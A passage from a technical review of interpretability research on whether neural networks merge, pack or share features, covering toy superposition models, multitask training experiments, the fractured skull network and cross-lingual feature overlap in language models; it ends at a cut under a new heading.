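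2. With less room, their directions lay side by side, so that each feature slightly raised the reading for the other.
3. With less room still, two correlated features a and b collapsed into a single direction. The network represented (a + b)/√2 and dropped (a − b)/√2.

Features that excluded one another tended to end up in opposite directions instead.

The arrangement of features depends on their sparsity as well as their correlation. One experiment used six features in three correlated pairs. When the features were very sparse, their directions formed a hexagon with the two members of each pair next to each other. As the features became less sparse, the pairs gradually collapsed.

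The third outcome is the closest that toy models come to the popular picture, in which a shortage of capacity turns two related patterns into one. Its price is easy to calculate. Suppose a and b each have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. Then (a + b)/√2 has variance 1 + ρ and (a − b)/√2 has variance 1 − ρ, out of a total of 2. A single direction therefore keeps

(1 + ρ)/2

of the variance. That is 95% at ρ = 0.9 but only 60% at ρ = 0.2. At ρ = 0 it is 50%, no better than representing one feature and ignoring the other.

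The merged network loses the difference a − b completely. Ignoring the offsets, its best estimate of either feature is their average, so if a is 1 and b is 0, it outputs 0.5 for both. If a stood for fur and b for ears, the output would indicate that an animal was probably present but not which of the two features the input contained.

An autoencoder always incurs this loss because its targets contain a and b separately, but a network trained on some other task might not. Suppose, as before, that a network has one negation detector for film reviews and another for medical notes. If later layers use only the fact that a phrase is negated, merging the detectors removes no information that they use.

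The common claim is about duplicate detectors in different domains, and the toy model gives no reason to expect these to merge. It merges features that occur together, but such detectors hardly ever do, since few texts are both film reviews and medical notes. Suppose each detector is active on a fraction p = 5% of inputs and the two are never active together. Their correlation is −p/(1 − p), or about −0.05, so a merged direction would keep only 47% of the variance. An antipodal pair, with the detectors in opposite directions along one dimension, would make no errors, because it fails only when both are active. If there are too few dimensions, the toy model therefore predicts that the detectors will be packed this way instead of merged.

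The toy model can also merge independent features. In a comment published alongside the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension, without the offsets b. When both features were important and not very sparse, the best solution could give them nearly the same weight, about 1/√2. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime.

In the extreme case where both features are always active, the merged network outputs (a + b)/2 for each, with an expected error of 1/12, compared with 1/3 for storing one feature and outputting zero for the other. The merged direction does better mainly because it carries the features' average level, which a network without offsets cannot supply in any other way. A network with offsets can store one feature and output the average of the other, which also gives an error of 1/12. So a merged direction in a trained network is weak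 evidence that the merged patterns had anything in common.

The shape of the arrangement also doesn't show whether features are related. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish incidental interference, between unrelated features that share space because they rarely occur together, from structural interference, between features that share space because they are related. In their example of structural interference, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a separate axis. The five features fit into three dimensions because each feature in the triangle takes up 2/3 of a dimension and each in the pair takes up 1/2. Ivanov and colleagues prove that when features in the toy model use all the available capacity, each one settles into a single subspace and interferes only with other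 features there. But three unrelated features can form the same triangle, so telling the two kinds of interference apart requires knowing something about the data.

### Ten thousand words in a few hundred dimensions

The correlations in these experiments were artificial. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used correlations from real text. They removed common function words from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the 10,000 most frequent words that remained. Each sample was a list of ones and zeros showing which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This "bag of words" ignores word order and repetition. They trained the same kind of ReLU autoencoder on about 1.6 million samples.

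The network's reconstruction of word i is

x̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ(wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ).

The first term comes from the word itself, and the sum is the interference from all the other words in the sample. If the features are independent, this interference is noise that the ReLU and a negative offset have to remove. But interference from correlated features can be informative. For example, a passage that contains "December" is more likely than most to contain "Christmas", so a contribution from "December" can improve the reconstruction of "Christmas". Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

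When the word "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network recovered almost nothing of it. In real passages, the network recovered more than half of the word's variance, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Beatles". When related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative offset and the ReLU kept the output for that word low.

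This saves capacity, but partly by inferring a word from the words that usually appear with it. The network has no accurate representation of "Beatles" on its own, and its reconstruction of "Christmas" was also weaker when the word appeared in an unusual context.

Weight decay favours projecting all the words onto the m strongest patterns of co-occurrence, because the sum of the squared weights is then exactly m. If the network instead packs d words together and filters out the interference, each wᵢ needs a length of about 1, so the sum is about d. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the sum is 200 for projection and about 10,000 for packing. Projection only works well if a few patterns account for most of the co-occurrences, which is roughly true of text.

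The results fitted this argument. In a network with 200 dimensions, the words clustered by meaning into groups such as verbs, proper names and sports. The science cluster had separate regions for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. At 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but they reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. Clusters also formed in networks trained on OpenWebText, a different collection, and in a small transformer trained to report which words had appeared so far in a text.

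### Clusters that are not mergers

The autoencoder arranged the month names in a circle, in calendar order. In WikiText, "January" appears more often with "February" and "December" than with "August", and the two strongest patterns in the month data already trace a circle before any network is trained. The autoencoder took this arrangement from the data and placed seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" towards the months they occur with.

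No two months had perpendicular directions, yet a linear readout recovered 98% of their variance, so the network had placed the months together without merging them. The months could stay distinct because they had several directions to spread over. Elhage and colleagues' correlated pairs collapsed because each pair had to fit into one direction while the difference between its members still carried a good deal of variance.

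In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues generated twelve features with a circular pattern of correlations and trained networks with 2 to 12 dimensions. Below six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle. From six to ten, it used antipodal pairs, and at twelve each feature had its own direction. The data were the same throughout, so only the number of dimensions determined whether features were placed together, packed or kept apart.

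In the networks trained on real text, this change happened at different widths for different words. The months moved into nearly perpendicular directions while the Roman numerals, which are rarer, still formed an ordered pattern. The same network could therefore have enough capacity for common features but too little for rare ones.

Some of the clustered words were nearly merged, though. Words for which the network recovered less than 30% of the variance still lay in the right clusters. In effect, the network had learned that a word belonged to medicine but not how it differed from other medical words. The representation was abstract only because the network lacked the capacity to tell the words apart.

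Geometry can also arise because a calculation requires it, rather than from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to state in which compass direction one American city lies from another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the data contained no correlations between cities. A linear readout still explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted to. Removing the coordinate directions reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 22%, while keeping only those directions left it at 93%. This network needed coordinates to calculate its answers, but the autoencoder does not calculate with its circle of months. Whether a language model calculates with its own circle of months is a separate question.

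### What superposition saves

Merging is one way to cope with limited capacity, but toy models suggest that packing alone can be very efficient. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) used a version of the same autoencoder to study how the loss falls as the network gets wider. The features were independent, and some were much more frequent than others.

The researchers controlled superposition with weight decay. Under strong weight decay, the network represented only the most frequent features, and its loss was roughly proportional to the total frequency of the features it left out. How quickly the loss fell with width depended on how many rare features there were and how rare they were. When the researchers reversed the penalty to push each feature's vector towards length 1, the network represented all the features in overlapping directions. The loss was then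 lower at the same width, and it fell roughly in inverse proportion to the width over a wide range of frequency distributions.

Interference shrinks roughly as 1/m because it enters the loss as the squared overlap between feature directions. When many directions are spread as evenly as possible in m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m. The rule breaks down if the feature frequencies are very uneven.

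Weight decay reduced superposition in these experiments but strengthened the clusters in those of Prieto and colleagues. The two results are compatible, and the difference probably comes from the data. Weight decay penalizes large weights in both cases. With independent features, the network can shrink its weights mainly by dropping some features, but it can represent correlated features with shared directions instead.

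Liu and colleagues then compared the toy model with four families of open language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and examined the output matrix, which has one direction per token. The squared overlaps between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. They estimated that the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04), close to the predicted exponent of −1.

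The match is suggestive but indirect. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis covers only the output matrix, not the intermediate layers, and that a similar exponent doesn't identify the mechanism. Width and depth also grow together in these model families, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to width.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that the loss includes three parts, which are inversely proportional to width, depth and the cube root of training time, respectively. Results from the Pythia family of language models are consistent with all three, though the evidence for width and depth is weaker because the family covers a limited range of sizes. Other model families provide further support.

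*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that the toy model has a critical width. Below it, the network represents only some of the features, and extra width reduces the loss only weakly. Above it, the network represents every feature and the loss falls as 1/m. The critical width grows roughly in proportion to the number of features that are active at once, rather than the total number. A network can therefore represent a very large number of rare features as long as few of them are active at once.

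These savings involve no merging, so a language model that represents far more features than it has dimensions has not necessarily combined similar patterns.

Packing saves only dimensions. A linear readout of d features from m dimensions still needs m × d weights, or two million for 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. Shi and colleagues found no general result showing that superposition improves parameter efficiency, sample efficiency or generalisation.

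### Storing features and computing with them

The researchers who build these models decide in advance what the features are. Each of the 10,000 words is a separate feature because it has its own place in the input and the output. Training determines how well the autoencoder represents any two words, but not whether they count as one feature or two. In a language model, training also determines what the features are, such as whether there is one negation feature or several, and toy models with a fixed list of features don't capture this.

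Most of these models also only reproduce their inputs, while the common claim is about mechanisms, such as an addition circuit, which have to compute something new. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) noted in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that earlier theory had dealt only with passing information through a bottleneck. They constructed a network by hand that determines whether both features in every pair are active, using fewer neurons than there are features.

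Computing still requires a much larger network than storing. Shi and colleagues review a result about networks that must be able to perform any task from a large family, where each task consists of d′ such pairwise checks. If only a few features are active at a time, the number of dimensions needed to store the d′ answers grows with the logarithm of d′. The number of neurons needed to compute them grows at least as fast as the square root of d′, given a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. Ignoring constant factors, a million answers would take tens of dimensions to store and thousands of neurons to compute. The common claim could therefore still hold in a way that the storage models cannot test. A network with ample room to store separate features could still have too few neurons to compute with them, and might gain more from sharing a circuit than from merging two directions.

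Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 neurons. A dedicated circuit needs two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values, so dedicated circuits could handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse, the network used individual neurons for several features at once. In one pattern, a neuron served two features at different strengths, and a second neuron suppressed the worst of the resulting interference.

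All 100 features needed the same function, absolute value. If the network reused one circuit for all of them by adding up its inputs and sending the total through it, there would be no way to tell which feature the answer belonged to. The network would need adapters to route each answer to the right output, and these could cancel out the benefit of reusing the circuit.

Accidents in the design of a toy experiment can make its results misleading. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) examined a network with 50 neurons that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions, one for each of 100 sparse inputs. The network did better than one that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. The paper traced this advantage to the experiment's design, which accidentally mixed some of each input into the target outputs for the others. Without that mixing, the advantage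 disappeared.

*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) removed the mixing and changed the loss from the square of each error to its fourth power. Shi and colleagues report that the network trained on squared error still handled half the inputs and ignored the rest, while the one trained on fourth powers spread its errors almost evenly across the inputs. The second network used five to seven neurons for each input and each neuron for ten to twelve inputs.

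The change occurs because two errors of 0.8 are worse than a single error of 1 when squared (1.28 against 1) but better when raised to the fourth power (0.82 against 1). The network had the same number of neurons and the same functions to compute in both cases, so limited capacity alone did not determine whether it shared its neurons. Language models are trained with a different loss, based on the probability they assign to the next token.

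## Controlled training: what makes a network share or duplicate

A network that has to solve several problems can learn one mechanism for two of them or a separate mechanism for each, whereas a toy autoencoder has a fixed list of features. Researchers can study which happens by training networks on tasks they designed, because they then know exactly what the tasks have in common.

### Ten questions about five quantities

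Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, gave a network stimuli that varied in five hidden quantities, which for berries might include colour and shape. A separate network first scrambled these quantities into a pattern spread over nearly 200 dimensions, with only about 4% of that network's neurons active for any one stimulus. The network being trained received this pattern instead of the quantities themselves.

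The main network learned to answer several yes-or-no questions about each stimulus. Each question split the five-dimensional space of quantities with a flat boundary placed at random, so a typical question depended on several quantities.

To measure abstraction, Johnston and Fusi made up a new question and trained a linear classifier to answer it from the activations of the last hidden layer. They trained the classifier on stimuli from only one half of the space and tested it on the other half, like training on red shapes and testing on blue ones. A stricter test, which detects even small distortions, used linear regression to predict the value of a quantity.

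With a single question, the activations collapsed onto one line that encoded little besides the answer. Abstraction rose as the researchers added questions. With eight, the classifier was more than 90% correct in the half it had not seen, and with nine, the regression's r² exceeded 0.8 there.

A simplified version of the network explains why. Let x be the five quantities and A a matrix with one row per question, so that the correct answers are sign(Ax). If r(x) stands for the activations of the last hidden layer and W for the output weights, the loss for one stimulus is

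L = ½ Σᵢ [sign(Ax) − W r(x)]ᵢ².

Training strengthens the part of r(x) that varies with the correct answers. For P questions about D quantities, that part has about min(P, D) dimensions. For example, the answers to ten questions about five quantities vary in roughly five dimensions, so a network can compute all ten from one five-dimensional code.

This argument depends on what the questions have in common, not on a shortage of neurons. Networks whose layers were all as wide as the input also developed abstract representations. Johnston and Fusi also tried "grid" tasks, which divide the space into chambers and assign each chamber a random answer. Knowing the answers to one grid task barely helps predict the answers to another, so the answers to P tasks vary in about P dimensions. Networks trained only on grid tasks did not develop a strongly abstract representation of the five quantities,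 however many tasks they learned.

A network trained on 15 ordinary questions together with more than 45 grid tasks still had a strongly abstract representation. It used a common code for the ordinary questions and added a smaller component for each grid task.

In a variation closer to the idea of separate domains, each question applied to only part of the space, as a rule for judging ripeness might apply to only one kind of fruit. The network still reached the same levels of abstraction, but it needed more questions (14) to do so.

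The abstract code also helped with new questions. A classifier reading from a network trained on ten questions learned a new question from few examples, almost as well as a classifier given the five quantities directly. This transfer again involved training only a readout on a fixed network, and the new questions were of the same kind as the old ones.

### One memory for many tasks

An abstraction score describes what a representation contains, but doesn't show whether the network computes with it in the same way in different tasks. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, studied the computation. They used recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in at every time step, and trained each one on 15 tasks modelled on laboratory experiments with people and animals. In MemoryPro, the network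 sees a direction on a circle, holds it through a delay and then responds in the same direction. In MemoryAnti, it responds in the opposite direction. A separate input indicates which task to perform.

Driscoll and colleagues searched for fixed points, which are states where the network's activity stops changing. A ring of fixed points can work as a memory, because the network settles on the ring and its position there records the direction. To find out whether two tasks used the same ring, they blended one task's instruction into the other's in small steps and followed the fixed points. If the points moved smoothly and remained equally stable, the researchers counted them as one mechanism.

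By this test, tasks that required remembering a direction shared one ring, while two other tasks that only required remembering which half of the circle a stimulus fell in shared a pair of fixed points. Three of the 15 tasks included a stage with a computation so unusual that the network apparently used a separate mechanism for it. Other tasks shared mechanisms with some tasks but not with others. The researchers found no mechanism common to DelayAnti and ReactPro, which differ in both the direction and the timing of the response, though they acknowledge that blending the two instructions differently might have revealed a link. DelayAnti did share its way of reversing a direction with MemoryAnti.

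Driscoll and colleagues thought networks might share fixed points because they were small, so they trained networks nearly ten times larger and removed the noise that makes a computation harder to perform reliably. These networks also shared fixed points, and they concluded that limited resources were not the cause. This is good evidence that networks can share without a shortage of capacity, but other pressures to share remained. The researchers' standard training used weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, which can favour sharing even in a network with spare capacity.

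The shared mechanisms also had the expected effects. Silencing a cluster of neurons active during delayed responses reduced performance on tasks with a delayed response but not on the other tasks.

To test transfer, the researchers trained a network on every task except MemoryAnti. They then froze it and trained only the weights from the new task's instruction input, one per neuron. The network learned MemoryAnti quickly. Training beforehand on just two tasks worked about as well, if one involved reversing a direction and the other involved remembering one. Networks that had never learned to reverse a direction learned MemoryAnti more slowly and less reliably.

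This is unusually direct evidence that transfer can follow from sharing, because the speed of learning changed when the researchers changed which mechanisms were available. Two of the tasks with unusual computations were harder to learn this way than by training the full network. Freezing the network also prevents harm to the earlier tasks, so the experiment is the most favourable case for transfer.

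### Learning A before B

*Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?* (An, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested transfer in language models by comparing models that learned task A and then task B with models that learned only B. Both tasks were translations between invented formal languages. The two tasks had the same grammar but used different words, so memorised word combinations from A would be useless in B.

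The training examples for B were deliberately too limited to teach the full grammar. Their sentences were nested at most two levels deep, while the test sentences were nested up to 12 levels deep or had modifiers in a new position. A model could do well on the test only if it had learned the rest of the grammar from A.

Practice on any translation task might help, so An and colleagues added a contrast task, C. It used the same words as A and the same source grammar, but reversed the word order in the rules for the target language. They ran all three schedules on T5-Base and GPT-2 Medium, two language models that had already been through general training on text. The figures are the percentages of test sentences that each model translated exactly:

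| Model | B only | A, then B | C, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 18.7 | 71.9 | 16.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 8.0 | 47.9 | 8.1 |

Task C gave no benefit, so the gain from A came from its grammar, not from extra practice. The researchers also traced what the models had learned about the grammar to a few attention heads in the middle layers.

The effect depended heavily on the model's earlier general training. A model that had seen a lot of ordinary text could extract a grammar from A and reuse it, but the result doesn't carry over to a model that starts from random weights. Tasks A and B also had the same grammar by design, whereas two natural domains usually share only some of their rules. Even in these ideal conditions, GPT-2 failed on more than half of the test sentences.

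### Changing the mix of languages

Languages provide a more natural test, because they express similar meanings with different words and partly different rules. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained language models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They trained four 12-layer models on web text and four 4-layer models on simple children's stories. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, and the rest was split equally among the other four languages.

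The researchers then trained cross-layer transcoders, which are relatives of the SAE. A transcoder reads the input to each MLP block and uses a small number of active features to predict the output of that block and later ones. For each feature, Harrasse and colleagues calculated the share p of its activity that fell in each language l, and from these shares a multilingual score:

H = −Σₗ pₗ log pₗ / log 5.

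A feature scores 0 if it is active in only one language, 0.43 if it is equally active in two and inactive in the others, and 1 if it is equally active in all five.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The pattern was much the same at every proportion of English. It also appeared in a model trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, where sharing peaked in layers 5 and 6. The middle layers can therefore share features across languages without a dominant language, although English-dominant models may still be biased towards English.

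The 4-layer models had similar scores in every layer. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern requires a minimum model size, but these models were also trained on different text, so depth may not be the reason. The similar scores mean only that sharing wasn't concentrated in the middle layers, not that the small models shared less.

Near the output, a small set of frequently active features determined which language the model produced. Suppressing the features for one language and activating those for another changed the output language. Some grammatical tasks, such as choosing an article, remained largely language-specific throughout.

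Although the languages shared middle layers, the models still performed better in some languages than in others. Some prompts that worked in English failed in translation, and the researchers traced the failures to weak features in the late layers, weak clusters in the middle layers and how text enters the model. Even a tokenizer built from equal amounts of each language often split Arabic words into small fragments, which the first few layers had to reassemble. The languages used the same mechanism, but some had poor adapters, in the sense used in the earlier parameter count.

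The measure may exaggerate sharing. If a transcoder uses one feature for two nearby directions that the model keeps separate, the score counts them as shared. The experiment on changing the output language shows that the late features matter, but it does not test the middle ones.

Real languages differ, so it is hard to say how much a model ought to share between them. Some researchers avoid this difficulty by training on two copies of one language. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) gives the copies separate vocabularies with no tokens in common, so the ideal model would need only one copy of everything except the words. The paper treats generalisation between the copies as an upper limit for real languages. *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) used a similar pairing of English and "Fake-English" to examine what makes a model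 multilingual. One of its hypotheses matches the capacity explanation, that a model with few parameters has to use them efficiently.

### The fractured skull

The main evidence on the other side comes from two networks described by Kumar and colleagues that draw a skull, one bred by people and the other trained by gradient descent. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel draws the picture. A researcher can also draw the activity of any hidden neuron this way, and so see everything the neuron does. Nobody can do this for a language model, because it has far too many possible inputs.

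To give both networks the same architecture, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the bred one in ordinary layers without changing what it computed.

The bred network contains only 24 distinct activation patterns, and particular neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose or the mouth. The trained network contains many more patterns, most of them irregular, and none of its 12 hidden layers represents the two sides of the skull as mirror images. Kumar and colleagues call such a representation fractured, because it splits one regularity into unconnected pieces, and entangled, because the pieces interfere with one another. They found the same contrast for two other bred pictures. Training also produced fractured representations in networks with only ReLU neurons.

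Individual neurons may be the wrong place to look for symmetry. A network could represent it cleanly along directions that each involve many neurons, and every neuron would then look messy. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, show that structure can be hidden this way in recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks. For two tasks that required unrelated computations, they looked for a way to divide the network so that deleting one part harmed only the first task and deleting another harmed only the second. In networks with the tanh activation function, dividing the neurons into groups scored 0.00 on their index of separation. Dividing the activation space along rotated directions scored 0.37, and allowing non-perpendicular directions raised the score to 0.47. Driscoll and colleagues had likewise found that the shared mechanisms in their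 tanh networks did not line up with individual neurons.

Kumar and colleagues anticipated the objection. They examined the trained skull network along the directions in which its activations varied most. They also changed many weights at once in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how the activations are described. The trained network still showed signs of fracture, while the bred one still varied in meaningful ways. Saha and colleagues also address a different problem. They show that two unrelated tasks can look mixed when they are separate, whereas the skull network's main fault is that it handles one regularity several times.

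The cause of the difference is harder to establish. Kumar and colleagues emphasise the order of learning. The skull's ancestors on Picbreeder were symmetrical long before they looked like anything, and they looked like faces before they looked like skulls, so each new detail built on an existing regularity. The trained network was fitted to the finished picture from the start. But the bred network also started small and grew, and people chose its ancestors, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these three factors.

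In 2011, Woolley and Stanley used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm as Picbreeder but aimed it at a fixed target picture, without people choosing along the way. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the original Picbreeder networks. Pursuing a fixed target may therefore matter more than whether the search uses gradient descent.

### Attempts to repair the fracture

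In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked whether gradient descent could find an orderly solution if the architecture made it easier. They kept the bred network's pattern of connections, reset the remaining weights to random values and trained it. The resulting network was partly organised and tended markedly towards left-right symmetry. Gradient descent can therefore learn the symmetry, at least when the network starts with the right connections.

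They also found a way to get suitable wiring without a bred network. Their method removes one of any two neurons in a layer with nearly the same activation pattern, retrains the network and repeats. For the skull, this reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons had clearer and more symmetrical patterns. Three other pruning methods left the same number of weights but did not have this effect.

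Do and colleagues scored the networks by nudging each remaining weight and using a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed a skull. The other pruning methods scored zero. Removing similar neurons scored only 0.05 to 0.07 across three pictures with the weakest optimiser, and better optimisers raised these scores. For each picture, the scores peaked at a particular network depth. The measure is crude, since a weight that does nothing would pass the test, but the comparison between networks of equal size is informative.

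This is the clearest sign that duplication contributed to the mess. It also shows that training alone did not remove the duplicates, since the researchers had to.

*Are UFOs Real?* changes the training objective instead. A second network, an autoencoder with a very narrow middle layer, compresses the main network's activation patterns, and the main network incurs a penalty when the autoencoder reconstructs them poorly. Rescaling the activations first prevents the main network from reducing the penalty by shrinking them. The autoencoder trains only on the patterns it already reconstructs best, which keeps it from adapting to the irregular ones.

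In successful runs, networks trained this way to draw a butterfly had more symmetrical neurons, though they drew the body slightly worse. The penalty also helped a small transformer learn division modulo 97. Such networks usually memorise their training examples long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. With weight decay alone, the median run needed 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems. The best version of the penalty reduced this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the median fell from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, although two of the eight runs with the penalty never reached 99%.

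Part of this gain may have a simpler cause than learned regularity. In two of the four versions, even an autoencoder with fixed random weights more than halved the time to generalise, perhaps because it forced the activations into fewer dimensions. The task also involves only one operation, so faster generalisation on it is not evidence of transfer between domains.

More regular representations did not always mean fewer copies. One of the butterfly networks had many redundant neurons with almost the same regular pattern. Ten copies of a pattern are as easy to compress as one, so a penalty on irregularity does little to discourage them.

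*Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Liao, 2024), an MIT thesis, reports a similar combination. Liao penalised the complexity of a network's circuits, which led to sparsity, weight tying (where different connections take the same value) and circuit duplication. Weight tying seems to fit the economy that the common claim predicts, while duplication seems to contradict it. The two are compatible if complexity means the length of a description. A second copy of a circuit adds little to the description, which can refer back to the first, but the network still needs a full set of weights to run it.

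### Which conditions changed sharing

Common structure among the tasks had the clearest effect. Adding questions about the same quantities made a representation more abstract, but adding unrelated questions did not. Recurrent networks shared only the computations that their tasks had in common. The data mixture mattered much less. Changing English from 20% to 90% of the text, or removing it, left the pattern of sharing largely unchanged.

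The experiments give little support to limited capacity as the main cause of sharing, since wide feedforward networks and large recurrent ones also shared features. Limited capacity might still increase sharing in language models, but An and colleagues found better abstraction in larger pre-trained models, which suggests otherwise.

The training method had large effects, but the evidence comes mainly from small networks that each draw a single picture. Initial wiring, pruning and an added penalty all changed how orderly those networks were. This agrees with the neural race results, where the size of the initial weights determined whether the network learned a shared solution.

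The network's representation of the skull may have fractured partly because the skull was the only thing it had to learn. Training covered every pixel, so storing the two halves separately caused no error, and there was no second task for which reusing either half would have helped. Johnston and Fusi's networks also failed to develop abstract representations when trained on only one task. Kumar and colleagues propose training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight and eventually a vast number, to see whether the halves ever unite. If they did, the number of tasks would explain much of the difference between the two sets of results. If they did not, there would be a considerably stronger case that the training method is responsible.

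## Observation: features shared between languages

Translation is close to a natural version of these controlled experiments. An English paragraph and its Chinese translation have the same meaning but almost no tokens in common, so a feature that is active on both probably represents more than the surface of the text. Harrasse and colleagues found such features in models trained on chosen mixtures of languages. Other researchers have looked for them in commercial and open models, and some have tested whether what a model learns in one language is available in another.

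### Counting the features two translations share

Lindsey and colleagues measured the overlap in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They collected paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features became active anywhere in each text. If F₁ and F₂ are the sets of active features for two versions of a paragraph in a given layer, the overlap is

J = |F₁ ∩ F₂| / |F₁ ∪ F₂|,

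the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in either. Some features are active on almost any text, so the researchers calculated the same ratio for unrelated paragraphs as a baseline.

If two texts each activate 100 features and share 50, half of each text's features also appear in the other, but J is only 0.33 because 150 features are active in at least one of them. When two texts activate the same number of features, the proportion of each text's features that also appear in the other is 2J/(1 + J).

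Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were much less so. This is probably because the early layers assemble words from tokens and the late layers turn the result back into tokens, and both steps depend on the language.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. The difference was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet.

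The more capable model shared more features, which is some evidence against the idea that limited capacity forces a network to share. But this is a single comparison between two models, which may have differed in training as well as size.

### Swapping the operation, the operand and the language

Two texts can activate the same features without the model using those features in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues therefore traced how Haiku completes a request for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They divided the computation into an operation (finding an opposite), an operand ("small") and an output language, and then changed each part separately:

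- To change the operation, they suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms, which they had taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- To change the operand, they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, also taken from an English prompt. The model gave a word for the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
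- To change the language, they replaced the early features that detect it. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

These edits are better evidence than overlap alone, since features found in English had the expected effect in French and Chinese. However, to swap the operation, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their normal activation, and the answer only began to change at about four times. That threshold was similar in all three languages, as one would expect if they use the same mechanism. Still, such a strong edit might work through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

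The circuits also matched less closely than the features did. Of the 27 features in the parts of the circuit that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence on the answer to remain in all three circuit diagrams after pruning. A feature can therefore be active in a language but contribute little to the answer. Part of the path from "opposite" to "large" also depended on changes in which tokens the attention heads attended to, which the tracing method could not follow.

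The multilingual features for "large" often had stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages, which depended more on additional features for producing specific words in specific languages. The features for an English opening quotation mark worked mainly by double inhibition, suppressing features that would have discouraged "large" in English and encouraged its equivalents in languages such as French. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual but that English is the default output. In terms of the earlier parameter count, all three languages use the same mechanism, and English needs the smallest output adapter.

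### Longer texts have more overlap

Jermyn and Gurnee (*Circuits Updates*, September 2025) revisited the overlap measurements and found that overlap increases with the length of the text. This could have been an artefact, because the score would rise with length regardless of meaning if it depended mainly on features that fire by accident or track position in a text. Alternatively, the model might build a fuller representation as it reads, and that representation might be more similar across languages.

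To separate the two explanations, Anthropic's team compared single sentences, which are not longer on average at the end of a paragraph than at the beginning. In paired English and French paragraphs, the last sentences usually had more overlap than the first, but in unrelated paragraphs they had less. Features that only track position would not produce opposite trends, so the result favours the explanation based on a fuller representation. The team describes these updates as preliminary, comparable to remarks at a lab meeting.

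An overlap score means little without the text's length and the score for unrelated texts, and studies differ in both.

### What changes when a sentence is translated

A translation changes the alphabet, the language and the wording at once. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, separated these changes by using Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Software can convert one into the other without changing anything else. For each of 300 sentences, Karne recorded the SAE features active at the last token in every layer of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. The table gives the average overlap and the approximate proportion of features in common if both sets are the same size.

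| What differs between the two sentences | Overlap | Features in common |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic) | 0.73 | 84% |
| Wording (English and an English paraphrase) | 0.63 | 77% |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both Cyrillic) | 0.50 | 67% |
| Alphabet, language and wording (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 | 56% |
| All of these and the meaning | 0.13 | 23% |

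The English sentence and the Russian paraphrase share only their meaning, yet their overlap is 0.39, three times the baseline, with a peak of 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. A paraphrase within English has an overlap of only 0.63, so even a perfectly language-neutral model would score below 1. Compared with that more realistic ceiling, 0.39 is a substantial amount of sharing.

Features shared between two languages were not always shared with a third. Karne selected features that were active on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence and whose automatically written labels described its content. These features were inactive on the Serbian version up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase. They were also inactive on Serbian in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as on the same text in Latin letters. These failures were most common where the model had probably seen the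 least training text.

### From 5% to 90%, depending on the model

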